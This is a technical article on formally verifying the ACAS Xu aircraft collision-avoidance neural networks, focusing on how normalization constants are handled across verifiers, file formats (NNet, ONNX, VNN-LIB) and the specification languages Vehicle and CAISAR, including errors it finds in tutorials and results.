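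The result is exact for the rounded system, including its floating-point errors, provided the check uses the same software and hardware behaviour as the deployed system. This avoids the mismatch between proofs that assume real arithmetic and networks that run in floating point. The method also works for any type of network that is fast enough to run on every grid point.

The set S_P still needs care at the edges of a region, where inputs can round to grid points outside it. Property 9 covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid points are 9 degrees, or 0.157 radians, apart. Angles between −0.4 and about −0.393 round to −0.471, outside the property's range. Jia and Rinard describe their 60 states as those within the input constraint. That number matches five distances, two angles, one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds, so it seems to omit the third angle. Including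 it would add at least 30 states to the check and require very little extra computation. Their results section also gives the required advisory as weak right, although their definition of the property correctly gives strong left. If the code followed the results section, it tested a different property.

The method makes the controller coarser. It treats all angles within 4.5 degrees of a grid point the same, which at a distance of 7,000 feet covers about 550 feet to either side. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest table entry still gave effective advice. The accuracy figures apply only at the grid points, and the large network disagrees with the table at about 12,600 of them. Speeds in the grid range only from 50 to 200 feet per second, so the tests don't cover property 1, which requires an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second.

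Enumeration is practical only for networks with few inputs. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a 28-by-28 image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. A proof for the rounded system also does not apply to the same network without the quantizer, because inputs between grid points remain unchecked.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single run of one network. In flight, the system runs about once a second, and each advisory changes the next set of inputs. Closed-loop verification checks this repeated process. At every step, the system converts the aircraft's positions in feet into a distance and an angle, rescales them, selects a network and turns the ownship according to the result.

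Corners are also not enough when preprocessing converts positions into distances and angles. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 feet ahead of the ownship and anywhere from 1,000 feet to its left to 1,000 feet to its right. The distance is 1,414 feet at both ends but 1,000 in the middle. Angles can be worse because they wrap around. If an intruder almost directly behind has angles of −175 and 175 degrees at the two ends, the interval between them contains nearly every direction except the one where the intruder is.

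Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this conversion by rounding the aircraft's positions, heading and speeds before calculating the network's inputs. They started from every near collision (a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation) and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. The rounded system is unsafe if this search reaches a starting point beyond 60,760 feet, where the advisory in their model is always clear of conflict. If the search runs out of states before reaching such a point, the rounded system is safe.

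Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, the first search usually found a collision in less than a minute, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. When they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

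In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. In another, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path, causing a collision.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several of the ten properties for these same networks, but left open whether those properties guarantee collision avoidance. These results show that they do not, because the aircraft can still collide. In the three-part proof described earlier, the step from the network's properties to the safety of the whole system therefore fails, even if the thresholds are converted carefully.

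Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for every permitted intruder speed when they restricted ownship speeds to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer steps. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1. The proof for the faster range applies only if the aircraft uses the rounding, because they did not prove the original system safe there.

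Bak and Tran also compared their method with random simulation. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude but only 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking, so most batches of that size in the second case would have contained none. Across 150 million level-flight simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 881.6.

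One of the collisions may come from the way the network represents angles. The intruder was flying at 390.1 feet per second, and a few seconds before the collision the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. The direction to the intruder had barely changed, but the normalized input jumped from −0.5 to 0.5, the full width of its range. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A network that received the sine and cosine of the angle would not have the jump. But those two inputs would always lie on a circle, so a verifier searching a box around them would again find points that represent no angle.

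## Where the normalization constants are kept

A fixed linear rescaling, such as the one in ACAS Xu, can go in the property, in the network's weights or in extra operations in the network file. The lower bound on distance in property 1 stays at 55,947.691 if the network file includes the rescaling, but becomes 0.6 if the property file contains the converted numbers.

| Placement | Who does the conversion | Distance bound in the property file | What a reader of the two files can recover |
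|---|---|---|---|
| In the property | The author of the property, by hand or with a script | 0.6 | The converted bounds only, unless comments give the originals |
| In the weights | Whoever exports or edits the network | 55,947.691 | The physical bounds, but not the means and ranges |
| In extra operations | Whoever exports or edits the network | 55,947.691 | The physical bounds, the means and the ranges |

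Comments can make converted bounds easier to trace. If they give both ends of the distance region in feet, a reader can calculate the range as (60,760 − 55,947.691)/(0.6798578 − 0.6), or about 60,261, and then the mean. This range and mean are the constants the property's author used, which may differ from those on the aircraft.

Moving the constants into the network file helps most when the aircraft runs that same file. A wrong mean then changes how the aircraft behaves, and the verifier may find a violation because it analyses the same faulty network. If the edited network is used only for verification, a wrong mean affects the proof but not the aircraft. The same is true of a wrong mean in a property file, which changes the region that the verifier checks.

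In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to merging networks. Most verifiers read properties in the VNN-LIB text format, whose first version allows only one network per property. People have therefore merged several networks into one ONNX file before verification, so the file they verify differs from the files that run.

### Folding the normalizer into the weights

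Folding changes the first and last layers so that the network takes physical inputs and returns scores in their original units. Let W₁ be the weights of the first layer and b₁ its added constants. Before applying ReLU, the layer computes W₁z + b₁. Substituting z = (x − μ)/σ gives

W₁((x − μ)/σ) + b₁ = W₁·diag(1/σ)·x + b₁ − W₁(μ/σ),

where multiplying by diag(1/σ) divides each column of W₁ by the range of its input. The folded layer therefore has

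W₁′ = W₁·diag(1/σ) and b₁′ = b₁ − W₁(μ/σ).

The last layer absorbs the denormalizer. If h is the list of values that reaches this layer, the raw outputs are W_L·h + b_L. Multiplying them by the output range r and adding the output mean m gives the scores, so

W_L′ = r·W_L and b_L′ = r·b_L + m,

with m added to every entry. The layers in between stay the same.

The hypothetical braking network computes max(0, 0.1 − z), where z = (d − 50)/100. Folding changes its weight from −1 to −0.01 and its constant from 0.1 to 0.1 + 50/100 = 0.6. The folded network takes the distance d in metres and computes max(0, 0.6 − d/100).

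Folding makes the weights differ widely in size. The table shows how folding changes an ACAS Xu node that starts with a weight of 1 on every input.

| Input | Weight after folding | Change to the added constant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.0000166 | −0.328 |
| Angle to the intruder | 0.159 | 0 |
| Intruder's heading | 0.159 | 0 |
| Speed of ownship | 0.000909 | −0.591 |
| Speed of intruder | 0.000833 | −0.500 |

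After folding, the distance weight is about 9,600 times smaller than the angle weights. In the last layer, a weight of 1 becomes about 374, which is 22.5 million times the folded distance weight.

This does little harm in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits even for small numbers. Rounding the distance weight has the same effect as moving the intruder by at most 0.004 feet. But in 16-bit arithmetic, 0.0000166 is too small to keep its full precision. For an intruder at 60,760 feet, rounding the weight has the same effect as moving the intruder about 89 feet.

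Using 8-bit weights can remove the distance input. Suppose all the weights in a layer share one step size, with 127 steps between zero and the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.159, each step is 0.00125, which is large enough that the distance weight rounds to zero.

Folding can also slow a verifier down. Many verifiers split a region into smaller pieces, and a simple way to do this is to halve the widest interval each time. In physical units, the region for property 1 is 4,812 feet wide in distance, 6.28 radians wide in each angle, and 55 and 60 feet per second wide in the two speeds. A verifier using this rule would halve the distance interval seven times before splitting anything else. In normalized space, the distance interval is 0.08 wide and each angle interval is 1 wide, so the verifier would start with the angles.

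Folding can also change a convolution layer's results near the edges of an image. The layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, and many such layers add a border of zeros so that the grid fits at the edges. A zero in the border stands for a pixel of the mean colour if the normalizer runs first, but for a black pixel after folding. Padding the image with the mean colour instead of zeros makes the folding exact.

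You can't recover the normalization constants from folded weights, because any means μ and positive ranges σ are consistent with them. A first layer with weights W₁′·diag(σ) and biases b₁′ + W₁′μ computes the same function when its inputs are normalized with μ and σ. Very small weights on the distance input are a sign that the constants were folded in, but they don't prove it.

A reader who has both versions of a network can recover the constants. Dividing a normalized weight by its folded counterpart gives the range for that input. The means then follow from b₁ − b₁′ = W₁′μ. For ACAS Xu, this is a system of 50 equations, one for each first-layer node, in five unknowns.

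### Extra operations in the network file

The normalizer can instead remain a separate step in the ONNX file, where the network begins by subtracting μ and dividing by σ, and ends by multiplying by r and adding m. This leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps the constants readable in the file. If the deployed normalizer does the same operations in the same precision, the rounding also matches. Folding can round differently because it combines the operations with the first layer.

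But the verifier has to support the added operations, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that tool developers have to add support for ONNX operations manually. Subtracting and dividing by constants are easy to support, but they can still expose faults in a tool. The inconsistent verdicts from Marabou's Python interface on properties 4, 5 and 9 appeared when the network included the rescaling. Some tools, including CAISAR, can add the operations to the network automatically.

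### What the NNet and ONNX files contain

The original ACAS Xu files are in the NNet format, which keeps the constants in its header. The weights below the header belong to the normalized network, so the constants affect a proof only if the program reading the file applies them.

The NNet reader in CAISAR (2025) reads the normalization constants but does not apply them. It normally rejects a file if the line of means or the line of ranges has the wrong number of values. It then builds the network from each layer's weights and biases, so a property for that network still needs normalized bounds.

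Converting an NNet file to ONNX can lose the constants. The Python package pycasx includes a converter, adapted from code by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, that can fold the constants into the weights, but this option is off by default. ModelVerification.jl's *NNet Converter* documents a script with the same option and default. With the default setting, the ONNX file contains only the normalized network.

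Converting an ONNX file back to NNet requires the user to supply the constants again. The reverse converter in pycasx accepts minima, maxima, means and ranges as optional inputs. The command for ModelVerification.jl takes only two file names, so the user cannot enter them. Converting a file to ONNX and back can therefore produce a valid NNet file with the wrong constants in its header.

The right header depends on whether the normalizer has been folded into the weights. Means of 0 and ranges of 1 leave the inputs unchanged, which is correct for a folded network but wrong for one that expects normalized inputs. If a folded network keeps its original header, a program that applies the header would rescale the inputs twice. The pycasx function that writes NNet files takes the weights and the constants as separate arguments, so the caller has to make sure they match.

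An exporter could also record the constants in an ONNX file's free-form metadata, but they would not affect the network's calculation unless another program read and applied them.

### What VNN-LIB records

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB identifies inputs and outputs only by number. For property 1, the distance threshold and the negated output condition could look like this:

```
; distance at least 55,947.691 feet
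(assert (>= X0 0.6))

; violation if the clear-of-conflict score exceeds 1,500
(assert (> Y0 3.9911256))
```

The lines that start with semicolons are comments, which verifiers skip. Changing "feet" to "metres" or deleting the comments would not affect the verdict. The format has no field for units or preprocessing.

Version 2.0 fixes several other weaknesses of the format by adding a formal grammar, support for several networks and a precise definition of what a query means. Daggitt (2025) announced these changes on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues explain that tools had adopted incompatible variants because version 1.0 had no formal grammar.

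An input declaration in the new version contains a name, a number type and a shape, but no unit. For example, the five ACAS Xu inputs could have the declaration

```
(declare-input X float32 [1,5])
```

The author could choose a more descriptive name, but the network takes one list of five numbers, so the name would apply to all five measurements. The ownship's speed would still be identified by its position, as in X[0,3]. A network with a separate input for each measurement could use names such as "distance_feet". However, VNN-LIB matches declarations to the network's inputs by order and doesn't require the names to agree with those in the ONNX file, so a misleading name would go undetected.

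The new type checks don't catch unit errors either. They can detect that a property is written for 32-bit floating-point numbers while the network takes integers. But a distance in feet and a normalized distance can both be 32-bit floating-point numbers, so a property written for one passes the check even if the network takes the other.

An author can nevertheless keep the physical threshold and the constants in the property itself. The language allows addition and multiplication, so the distance condition could be

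```
(assert (>= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0,0]) 19791.091) 55947.691))
```

This converts the normalized input back to feet before comparing it with the threshold. Version 1.0 has the same arithmetic operations, so the approach isn't new, but some verifiers may not accept it. The input parser in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, for example, returns a lower and an upper bound for each input. Daggitt says the new standard defines subsets of the language for different verifiers and a standard way for a verifier to report what it supports.

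Version 2.0 also makes it possible to keep the normalizer in its own ONNX file. A query can declare several networks and link their values, a feature that Roy and colleagues illustrate with encoders and decoders. The start of such a query for ACAS Xu could be

```
(declare-network normalizer
  (declare-input measured real [1,5])
  (declare-output rescaled real [1,5]))

(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
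  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (== rescaled[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (>= measured[0,0] 55947.691))
```

The full query would link the other four inputs in the same way and add the remaining conditions. All its input bounds would be in physical units, and neither network file would need editing. The type "real" allows the verifier to treat the networks as exact real-valued functions, although the deployed networks round their results. Even then, the proof would apply to the aircraft's software only if the aircraft used the same normalizer.

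Roy and colleagues also note that people sometimes fail to record which versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB they used. The normalization constants belong in the same record, because without them nobody can tell which encounters a normalized property covers.

### Property 3 in four tools

Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, or between about −0.3035 and −0.2986 in normalized space. Some tools require the user to enter the distances in feet, and others require the normalized values.

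In DNNV, the user writes the physical bounds, means and ranges in a Python script that normalizes the bounds, so a reader can check each step of the calculation. But the script refers to the network only as "N", and the user chooses the network file separately. If someone runs the script on a network with different constants, the script still uses the old ones.

NNV takes the bounds from the VNN-LIB file without converting them. Its tutorial describes the distance input in feet, but with a normalized property file it would print the range as −0.3035 to −0.2986. The tutorial also labels the distance x1 because MATLAB counts from 1, while it is X0 in the VNN-LIB file. Someone who used the printed labels to edit the property file would change the angle instead of the distance.

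When NNV imports an ONNX network, the user specifies the order of its dimensions, such as batch and channels for ACAS Xu. The general workflow in NNV's documentation has no setting for input scale. NNV can export a property to VNN-LIB, but the export command takes only the bounds, the output conditions and a file name.

Marabou's reader for NNet files accepts either pair of numbers, depending on an option called "normalize". If the option is on, the reader folds the constants into the network and the user enters 1,500 and 1,800. If it is off, which is the default, the property must have "the normalization already incorporated", according to the documentation.

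The reader also has a function that runs the network on a single input, with separate options for normalizing inputs and restoring outputs. Both are off by default. Someone checking a counterexample to property 1 could turn on the input option but forget the output option, and compare a raw output of 4 with the limit of 1,500. The counterexample would look false, even though that output corresponds to a score of about 1,503.

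MathWorks uses the values 1,500 and 1,800 without normalizing them because its networks already include the normalizer. It also flips the sign of the scores so that the highest one wins. Its last layer therefore has weights −r·W_L and constants −(r·b_L + m), where W_L and b_L are the last-layer weights and constants of the normalized network, and r and m are the scale and offset that undo the output normalization.

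MathWorks reverses the folding of the input normalization before it runs the verifier α,β-CROWN, so that it can use the settings the verifier's developers published for the competition's ACAS Xu networks. Its code multiplies the first-layer weights by the input ranges, changes the biases from b₁′ to b₁′ + W₁′μ, and converts the property's bounds.

The code leaves the scores reversed, which accounts for the 15-point shift described earlier and for the changed verifier setting, "loss_reduction_func".

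The example then exports the rescaled network as an ONNX file. The file name includes the property, the previous advisory and the time index, but not the change of scale. A later user would have to find the code that produced the file or inspect the weights to tell whether the network takes distances in feet.

### Why the competition uses normalized networks

A competition has good reason to keep the converted numbers, because all the verifiers it compares need to solve the same problem. An ONNX network and a list of normalized bounds are enough to specify that problem. If each tool converted the thresholds itself, small rounding differences could produce different regions. The VNN-COMP website points developers to a shared Python parser for VNN-LIB and a common system for submitting tools and benchmarks.

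Normalized networks are also easier to support because they need no extra operations and their weights don't have the large differences in size that folding creates. Replacing them with folded versions would make results harder to compare with those from earlier years, since a verifier could take more or less time to solve the same physical problem.

As with the image benchmarks, a wrong conversion doesn't make the comparison between tools unfair, but it would matter to an engineer who wanted to use the result as evidence about real aircraft.

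If each benchmark came with its normalizer in a separate file, competing tools could ignore the file, and engineers could use it to convert the bounds and counterexamples back to physical units. Engineers would still have to confirm that the file's constants match those in the deployed system.

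## Specification languages that include the normalizer

With the tools described so far, someone has to convert the thresholds or edit the network by hand before the verifier can check a requirement stated in physical units. A specification language can automate this step. The user writes the requirement in feet and radians, defines the normalizer as a function alongside it, and runs a compiler that prepares the verifier's input. Vehicle and CAISAR both work this way. Vehicle converts the property and leaves the network file unchanged, while CAISAR keeps the property in physical units and adds the normalizer to the network.

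### Property 3 in Vehicle

Vehicle is a programming language for stating properties of neural networks. The tutorial on Vehicle's website uses property 3 of ACAS Xu, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The specification declares the network only as a function from five real numbers to five real numbers. The user names the ONNX file on the command line, so one specification can be used with many networks.

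The tutorial has two names for a list of five numbers: "Input" for the numbers the network reads and "UnnormalisedInput" for the physical measurements. The normalizer is a function from the second to the first. For each input i, it computes

(xᵢ − meanᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ).

Another function, normAcasXu, applies the normalizer and then the network (f∘e). The property refers only to this function, so the user can write the distance limits as 1,500 and 1,800 and the minimum ownship speed as 980. Property 3 needs no denormalizer, but Property 1 does, and the tutorial sets it as an exercise.

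Vehicle's type-checker catches some mistakes that a VNN-LIB file would hide. For example, it rejects a specification that refers to a sixth input. But it would not stop a user from normalizing twice. UnnormalisedInput is only a synonym for Input, so the compiler treats them as the same type and accepts

```
acasXu (normalise (normalise x))
```

For an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, this expression gives the network an input that represents a distance of about −0.3 feet. The type-checker also accepts "acasXu x", which skips the normalizer, and it would let a user add a distance to an angle because both are real numbers.

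A separate type for physical measurements would catch these mistakes if only the normalizer could convert them to normalized values. The core language that Daggitt and colleagues set out in 2026 has no such type. Its types record whether a value is a number or a Boolean and how many entries a list has, but not what the entries measure.

### How the compiler builds a query

The compiler's main difficulty is that a VNN-LIB query has variables only for a network's inputs and outputs. It has no variable for the distance in feet, so the compiler must express every physical quantity in terms of the network's inputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The algorithm works as follows for property 3, with x for the physical measurements, z for the network's inputs and y for its outputs.

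1. The property makes a claim about every x, so the compiler negates it and asks for an x that breaks it. Such an x must lie within the valid range, describe a close intruder straight ahead and approaching, and give clear of conflict the lowest score. "Lowest" becomes four comparisons, from y₀ < y₁ to y₀ < y₄.
2. Each time the specification applies the network, the compiler creates new variables z and y and records the equation z = normalise(x). Each of the four comparisons applies the network twice, so this step can produce eight copies of the network.
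3. The compiler splits the equation between the two lists into five separate equations, such as z₀ = (x₀ − 19,791.091)/60,261.
4. It solves each equation for the physical variable, which gives x₀ = 19,791.091 + 60,261z₀ for the distance, and substitutes the answer wherever x₀ appears. The condition 1,500 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1,800 becomes a condition on z₀. After five substitutions, no physical variables remain.
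5. The eight copies of the network now have provably equal inputs, so the compiler merges them into one. Otherwise the verifier would have to analyse eight networks at once, which could take exponentially longer.
6. The compiler writes the remaining conditions as a query. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to physical units.

The resulting range for the distance is about −0.303531 to −0.298553, the same as in the conversion by hand. Step 4 is the same substitution as before, but the compiler handles the arithmetic and the direction of each inequality.

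The windy-road car example confirms that the method also works for constraints that link several variables. Daggitt and colleagues print the two queries that Vehicle generates for it. Both limit the rescaled sensor readings to between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One query is for an output with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75, and the other is for an output with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25. These are the only two ways to violate the hand-derived condition, which keeps y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4 between −1.25 and 1.25.

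The compiler produced a total of 42 queries for all ten ACAS Xu properties in 0.47 seconds on a laptop processor, excluding type-checking. The number of queries matches the total number of ways the properties can fail.

| Property | Ways to break the output condition | Parts of the input region | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
| 5, 9 and 10 | 4 each | 1 each | 12 |
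| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, so it fails if any of the other four scores is at least as low. Property 6 has a similar condition, but its region has one part on each side of the ownship. Property 8 allows either weak left or clear of conflict to be lowest. A counterexample needs a score at least as low as weak left's and a score at least as low as clear of conflict's, which gives 4 × 4 combinations. Anyone writing these queries by hand would have to repeat the converted bounds in each one.

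Image networks have far more variables. The number of steps needed to solve general linear equations grows with the cube of the number of variables, reaching about 480 million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The compiler avoids most of this work by trying to solve for a whole image at once before solving for single pixels. In tests on a robustness property with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. When Daggitt and colleagues disabled this shortcut, compilation became impractical even for fairly small networks.

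### Which normalizers the compiler can handle

Step 4 works only if the compiler can solve the normalizer's equations for the physical variables. A linear equation solver is enough for any fixed rescaling with nonzero ranges, and also for steps that mix inputs. For example, if a network receives the sum and the difference of two measurements, z₀ = x₀ + x₁ and z₁ = x₀ − x₁, the compiler finds x₀ = (z₀ + z₁)/2 and x₁ = (z₀ − z₁)/2. A normalizer that divides by a standard deviation computed from the image would need a much more powerful solver.

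The compiler can, in principle, handle preprocessing that enlarges an image. If preprocessing copies one pixel into four network inputs, the compiler can solve for the pixel using the first copy, and the other three equations then set the remaining copies equal to the first. The query excludes images that preprocessing cannot produce, which a plain box would include, but the verifier must support equations between inputs.

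Clipping is harder to handle because every distance above 60,760 feet gives the same network input, 0.6799. The equation z₀ = 0.6799 therefore can't be solved for the distance, and the published algorithm reports an error when it can't solve for a variable. The overview of Vehicle by Daggitt and colleagues also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables from a set of inequalities. This method could handle a clipped distance because the remaining conditions on it are only upper and lower limits.

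Vehicle also cannot prove properties that its verifier doesn't support. In particular, it rejects a requirement that for every input of one kind there exists another input related to it in some way, because the verifier can only check whether a query has a solution.

### The constants in the tutorial

The compiler uses whatever constants the specification contains. Vehicle's tutorial lists a minimum and a maximum for each ACAS Xu input. The normalizer divides by the difference between them, and a validity condition restricts each input to the range between them. The table compares these values with those in the header of the network files.

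| Input | Limits in the tutorial | Divisor in the tutorial | Limits in the header | Range in the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 60,261 | 60,261 | 0 to 60,760 | 60,261 |
| Both angles | ±3.141592 | 6.283184 | ±3.141593 | 6.283185 |
| Speed of ownship | 0 to 1,200 | 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 1,200 |

For distance, the same limits cannot both set the correct divisor and cover the full input range. The true limits would give a divisor of 60,760 instead of the correct 60,261. The tutorial gives the maximum as 60,261, which makes the divisor right but excludes intruders between 60,261 and 60,760 feet away. Property 3 is unaffected because it only covers distances up to 1,800 feet, but properties 1 and 2 would lose 499 feet of a region 4,812 feet wide.

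For the ownship's speed, the true limits would have given the right divisor, 1,100, but the tutorial gives the minimum as 0 instead of 100 and so divides by 1,200. The lower limit in property 3, 980 feet per second, becomes 0.275 instead of 0.3. For a network that uses the header's constants, 0.275 represents 952.5 feet per second and the converted upper limit represents 1,154.2, so the verifier checks that range instead of 980 to 1,200. A proof would not cover the top 46 feet per second of the intended range.

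The effect on property 1 is much larger. Anyone who reused the tutorial's normalizer for the exercise would check ownship speeds from about 1,103.8 to 1,154.2 feet per second instead of 1,145 to 1,200, which covers only a sixth of the intended range. Because 499 feet of the distance range are also missing, a proof would cover about 15% of the intended combinations of distance and ownship speed.

The tutorial's result for property 3 shows how such an error can affect a counterexample. Vehicle reports that network 1_7 violates the property for an intruder at 1,799.988667 feet, with an ownship speed of 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of 960. If the run used the constants in the listing, the network received 0.275 for the ownship's speed, when the correct input for 980 feet per second is 0.3. In that case, the counterexample describes an ownship flying at 952.5 feet per second, which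 is outside the range that property 3 covers.

Network 1_7 may still violate property 3 at some other input. Katz and colleagues left it out of the 42 networks on which they proved the property, so the tutorial's result does not contradict theirs. Running the deployed normalizer and the network at the reported physical values would show whether this counterexample is real.

The intruder's heading in the counterexample is 3.09999732192, slightly below the required 3.10. With the tutorial's constants, it normalizes to exactly 0.49338, and the distance and angle also normalize to numbers with at most six decimals. A program in the chain seems to have rounded the values to six places before Vehicle converted them back. The difference is harmless for an aircraft, but it puts the reported point outside the region. If the rounding happened in the query rather than in the answer, the verifier would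 also have missed the last 0.011 feet below 1,800.

The comments in the tutorial give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, although the thresholds are in feet. The compiler ignores comments, but a reader who trusted them would think the property started at 1,500 metres, or 4,921 feet.

Keeping the divisors apart from the limits would fix the distance and speed errors. The normalizer would become

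```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i - mean ! i) / (range ! i)
```

with the ranges copied from the header. The validity condition could then use the true limits without affecting the conversion.

### Exporting the result to a proof assistant

Vehicle exports a verified property as code for a proof assistant, still in physical units, so that a larger proof can use it. In Agda, the car's controller is a function that takes sensor readings in metres, and the person proving the car safe never sees the rescaled bounds of 0.09375 and 0.90625.

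Agda receives neither the network's weights nor a full proof of the property. Large networks would slow a proof assistant down too much, so Daggitt and colleagues represented the network only as an ONNX file outside Agda. When Agda checks the exported code, it queries Vehicle, which looks up whether the property holds in a stored record of the verification, called the proof cache, instead of running the verifier again. The cache matters because Agda users often recheck their work several times a minute.

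The cache also contains a hash of the network file, a short code that changes when the file changes. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until they verify the new file.

The hash doesn't protect against stale normalization constants. If retraining changes the mean distance as well as the network, the old proof correctly fails. But if the developers rerun Vehicle without updating the specification, Vehicle will check the new network with the old mean. If the check succeeds, the Agda proof will pass again, even though the normalizer in the specification no longer matches the one on the aircraft.

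Exporting to Agda also requires deciding whether each true-or-false expression is a Boolean value, which a program can compute, or a proposition, which needs a proof. The condition of an "if" has to be Boolean, but a claim about infinitely many inputs has to be a proposition, because no program can test them one by one. Vehicle hides this distinction from the user. Its type-checker works out which form each expression needs, and if a function is needed in both forms, the compiler generates two versions of it.

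By 2026, Vehicle could also export to the proof assistants Rocq and Isabelle/HOL and to the industrial prover Imandra, although only the Agda and Rocq exports used the proof cache. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof about the car in all four systems. They also used Rocq to prove, in a continuous-time model, that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe over unlimited time.

In all these proofs, the link between the physical property and the verifier's query depends on Vehicle's compiler being correct. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the compiler as well as the proof assistant, but consider the risk low because the language is small. They wrote machine-checked proofs that translation from the core language to verifier queries is sound, but these do not cover the export to proof assistants, for which the 2026 paper gives a written argument. *Compiling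 High-Level Neural Network Specifications* also leaves a fully formal proof of its algorithm to future work.

### How CAISAR edits the network

CAISAR extends Why3, a platform for proving programs correct, and its users write properties in Why3's language, WhyML. Alberti and colleagues state property 1 as a contract for a short program. The program takes five physical measurements, normalizes them, runs the network and restores the clear-of-conflict score to its original scale. The contract's precondition is that the measurements are valid and the intruder is distant and slow, and its postcondition is that the result is at most 1,500.

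Many verifiers cannot accept this program directly, because it does arithmetic on the measurements before they reach the network. CAISAR moves that arithmetic into the network graph, the sequence of operations in an ONNX file. For property 1, the new graph

- picks out each of the five measurements;
- subtracts its mean and divides by its range;
- joins the five results into a single list;
- runs the original network on that list;
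- picks out the clear-of-conflict output, multiplies it by the output range and adds the output mean.

The property sent to the verifier then contains only physical limits, such as 55,947.691 feet and a score of 1,500. An option described in CAISAR's change log saves the edited network as an ONNX file, so a user can run it on a familiar encounter and inspect what the verifier received.

The edited graph may round differently from the deployed normalizer. By default, CAISAR replaces division by a constant with multiplication by the constant's reciprocal, so it would multiply an ownship speed by 1/1,100 rather than divide it by 1,100. It also selects a measurement by multiplying the list of measurements by a column with a 1 in that measurement's position and 0s elsewhere. According to a comment in the code, these choices should eventually depend on the verifier.

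### Two ways to state the same property

CAISAR's example file contains two versions of each ACAS Xu property. The older version makes a claim about every normalized input z. It converts z to physical units to test whether the encounter belongs to the region, but gives the network z itself. The newer version makes a claim about every physical measurement x and normalizes it before running the network. If d is the function that converts network inputs back to physical units, the two versions are

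for all z: A(d(z)) ⇒ B(u(f(z)))

for all x: A(x) ⇒ B(u(f(e(x)))).

The two versions are equivalent if d exactly reverses e. But the older version never uses e, the function that runs on the aircraft. An error in d can make the older version's region wrong even when the specification's normalizer is correct. If the aircraft clipped large distances, no d could reverse the clipping.

The newer version follows the same steps as the aircraft, so an engineer can compare its normalizer line by line with the deployed code, but the verifier has to handle arithmetic that comes before the original network. The older version does not change the network's inputs and uses arithmetic only to describe the region.

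The newer version still wouldn't prevent double normalization. CAISAR's normalizer takes and returns a value of type "input", so a second call would pass the type-checker, as it does in Vehicle.

### Verifying the edited networks

Alberti and colleagues compared the two kinds of query on all ten properties with four verifiers: Marabou, Marabou's Python interface maraboupy, PyRAT and nnenum. The table gives the results for PyRAT and nnenum, with times in seconds averaged over three runs. "Normalized" means the original network with converted bounds, and "physical" means the edited network with bounds in physical units.

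| Property | PyRAT, normalized | PyRAT, physical | nnenum, normalized | nnenum, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 8 | proved, 11 | proved, 4 | proved, 4 |
| 2 | proved, 19 | proved, 38 | proved, 4 | crash |
| 3 | timeout | timeout | proved, 4 | proved, 4 |
| 4 | proved, 25 | timeout | proved, 4 | proved, 4 |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | proved, 4 | proved, 5 |
| 6 | proved, 156 | timeout | proved, 7 | crash |
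| 7 | timeout | timeout | violated, 119 | crash |
| 8 | timeout | timeout | violated, 4 | violated, 4 |
| 9 | proved, 61 | timeout | proved, 6 | proved, 9 |
| 10 | proved, 13 | timeout | proved, 4 | proved, 5 |

PyRAT proved six properties with normalized bounds, but with the edited network it proved only the first two and timed out on the other four. On property 10, for example, it went from a proof in 13 seconds to no answer after 246 seconds. Alberti and colleagues write that the edit preserved PyRAT's outcome for every property, which is true only in the sense that PyRAT never gave contradictory verdicts.

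Their explanation is that the edit adds many small operations by handling each measurement separately, whereas verifiers work best on large lists of numbers. The physical scale of the inputs could also contribute, since some verifiers would split the wide distance interval first. Testing networks with the normalizer folded into the weights would help separate these causes, because folding keeps the physical scale without adding operations.

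The nnenum results show that the slowdown is not inevitable. The verifier gave the same verdict on seven properties, usually within a second of its original time, and crashed on the other three. Alberti and colleagues attribute the crashes to a known bug in how nnenum reads ONNX files.

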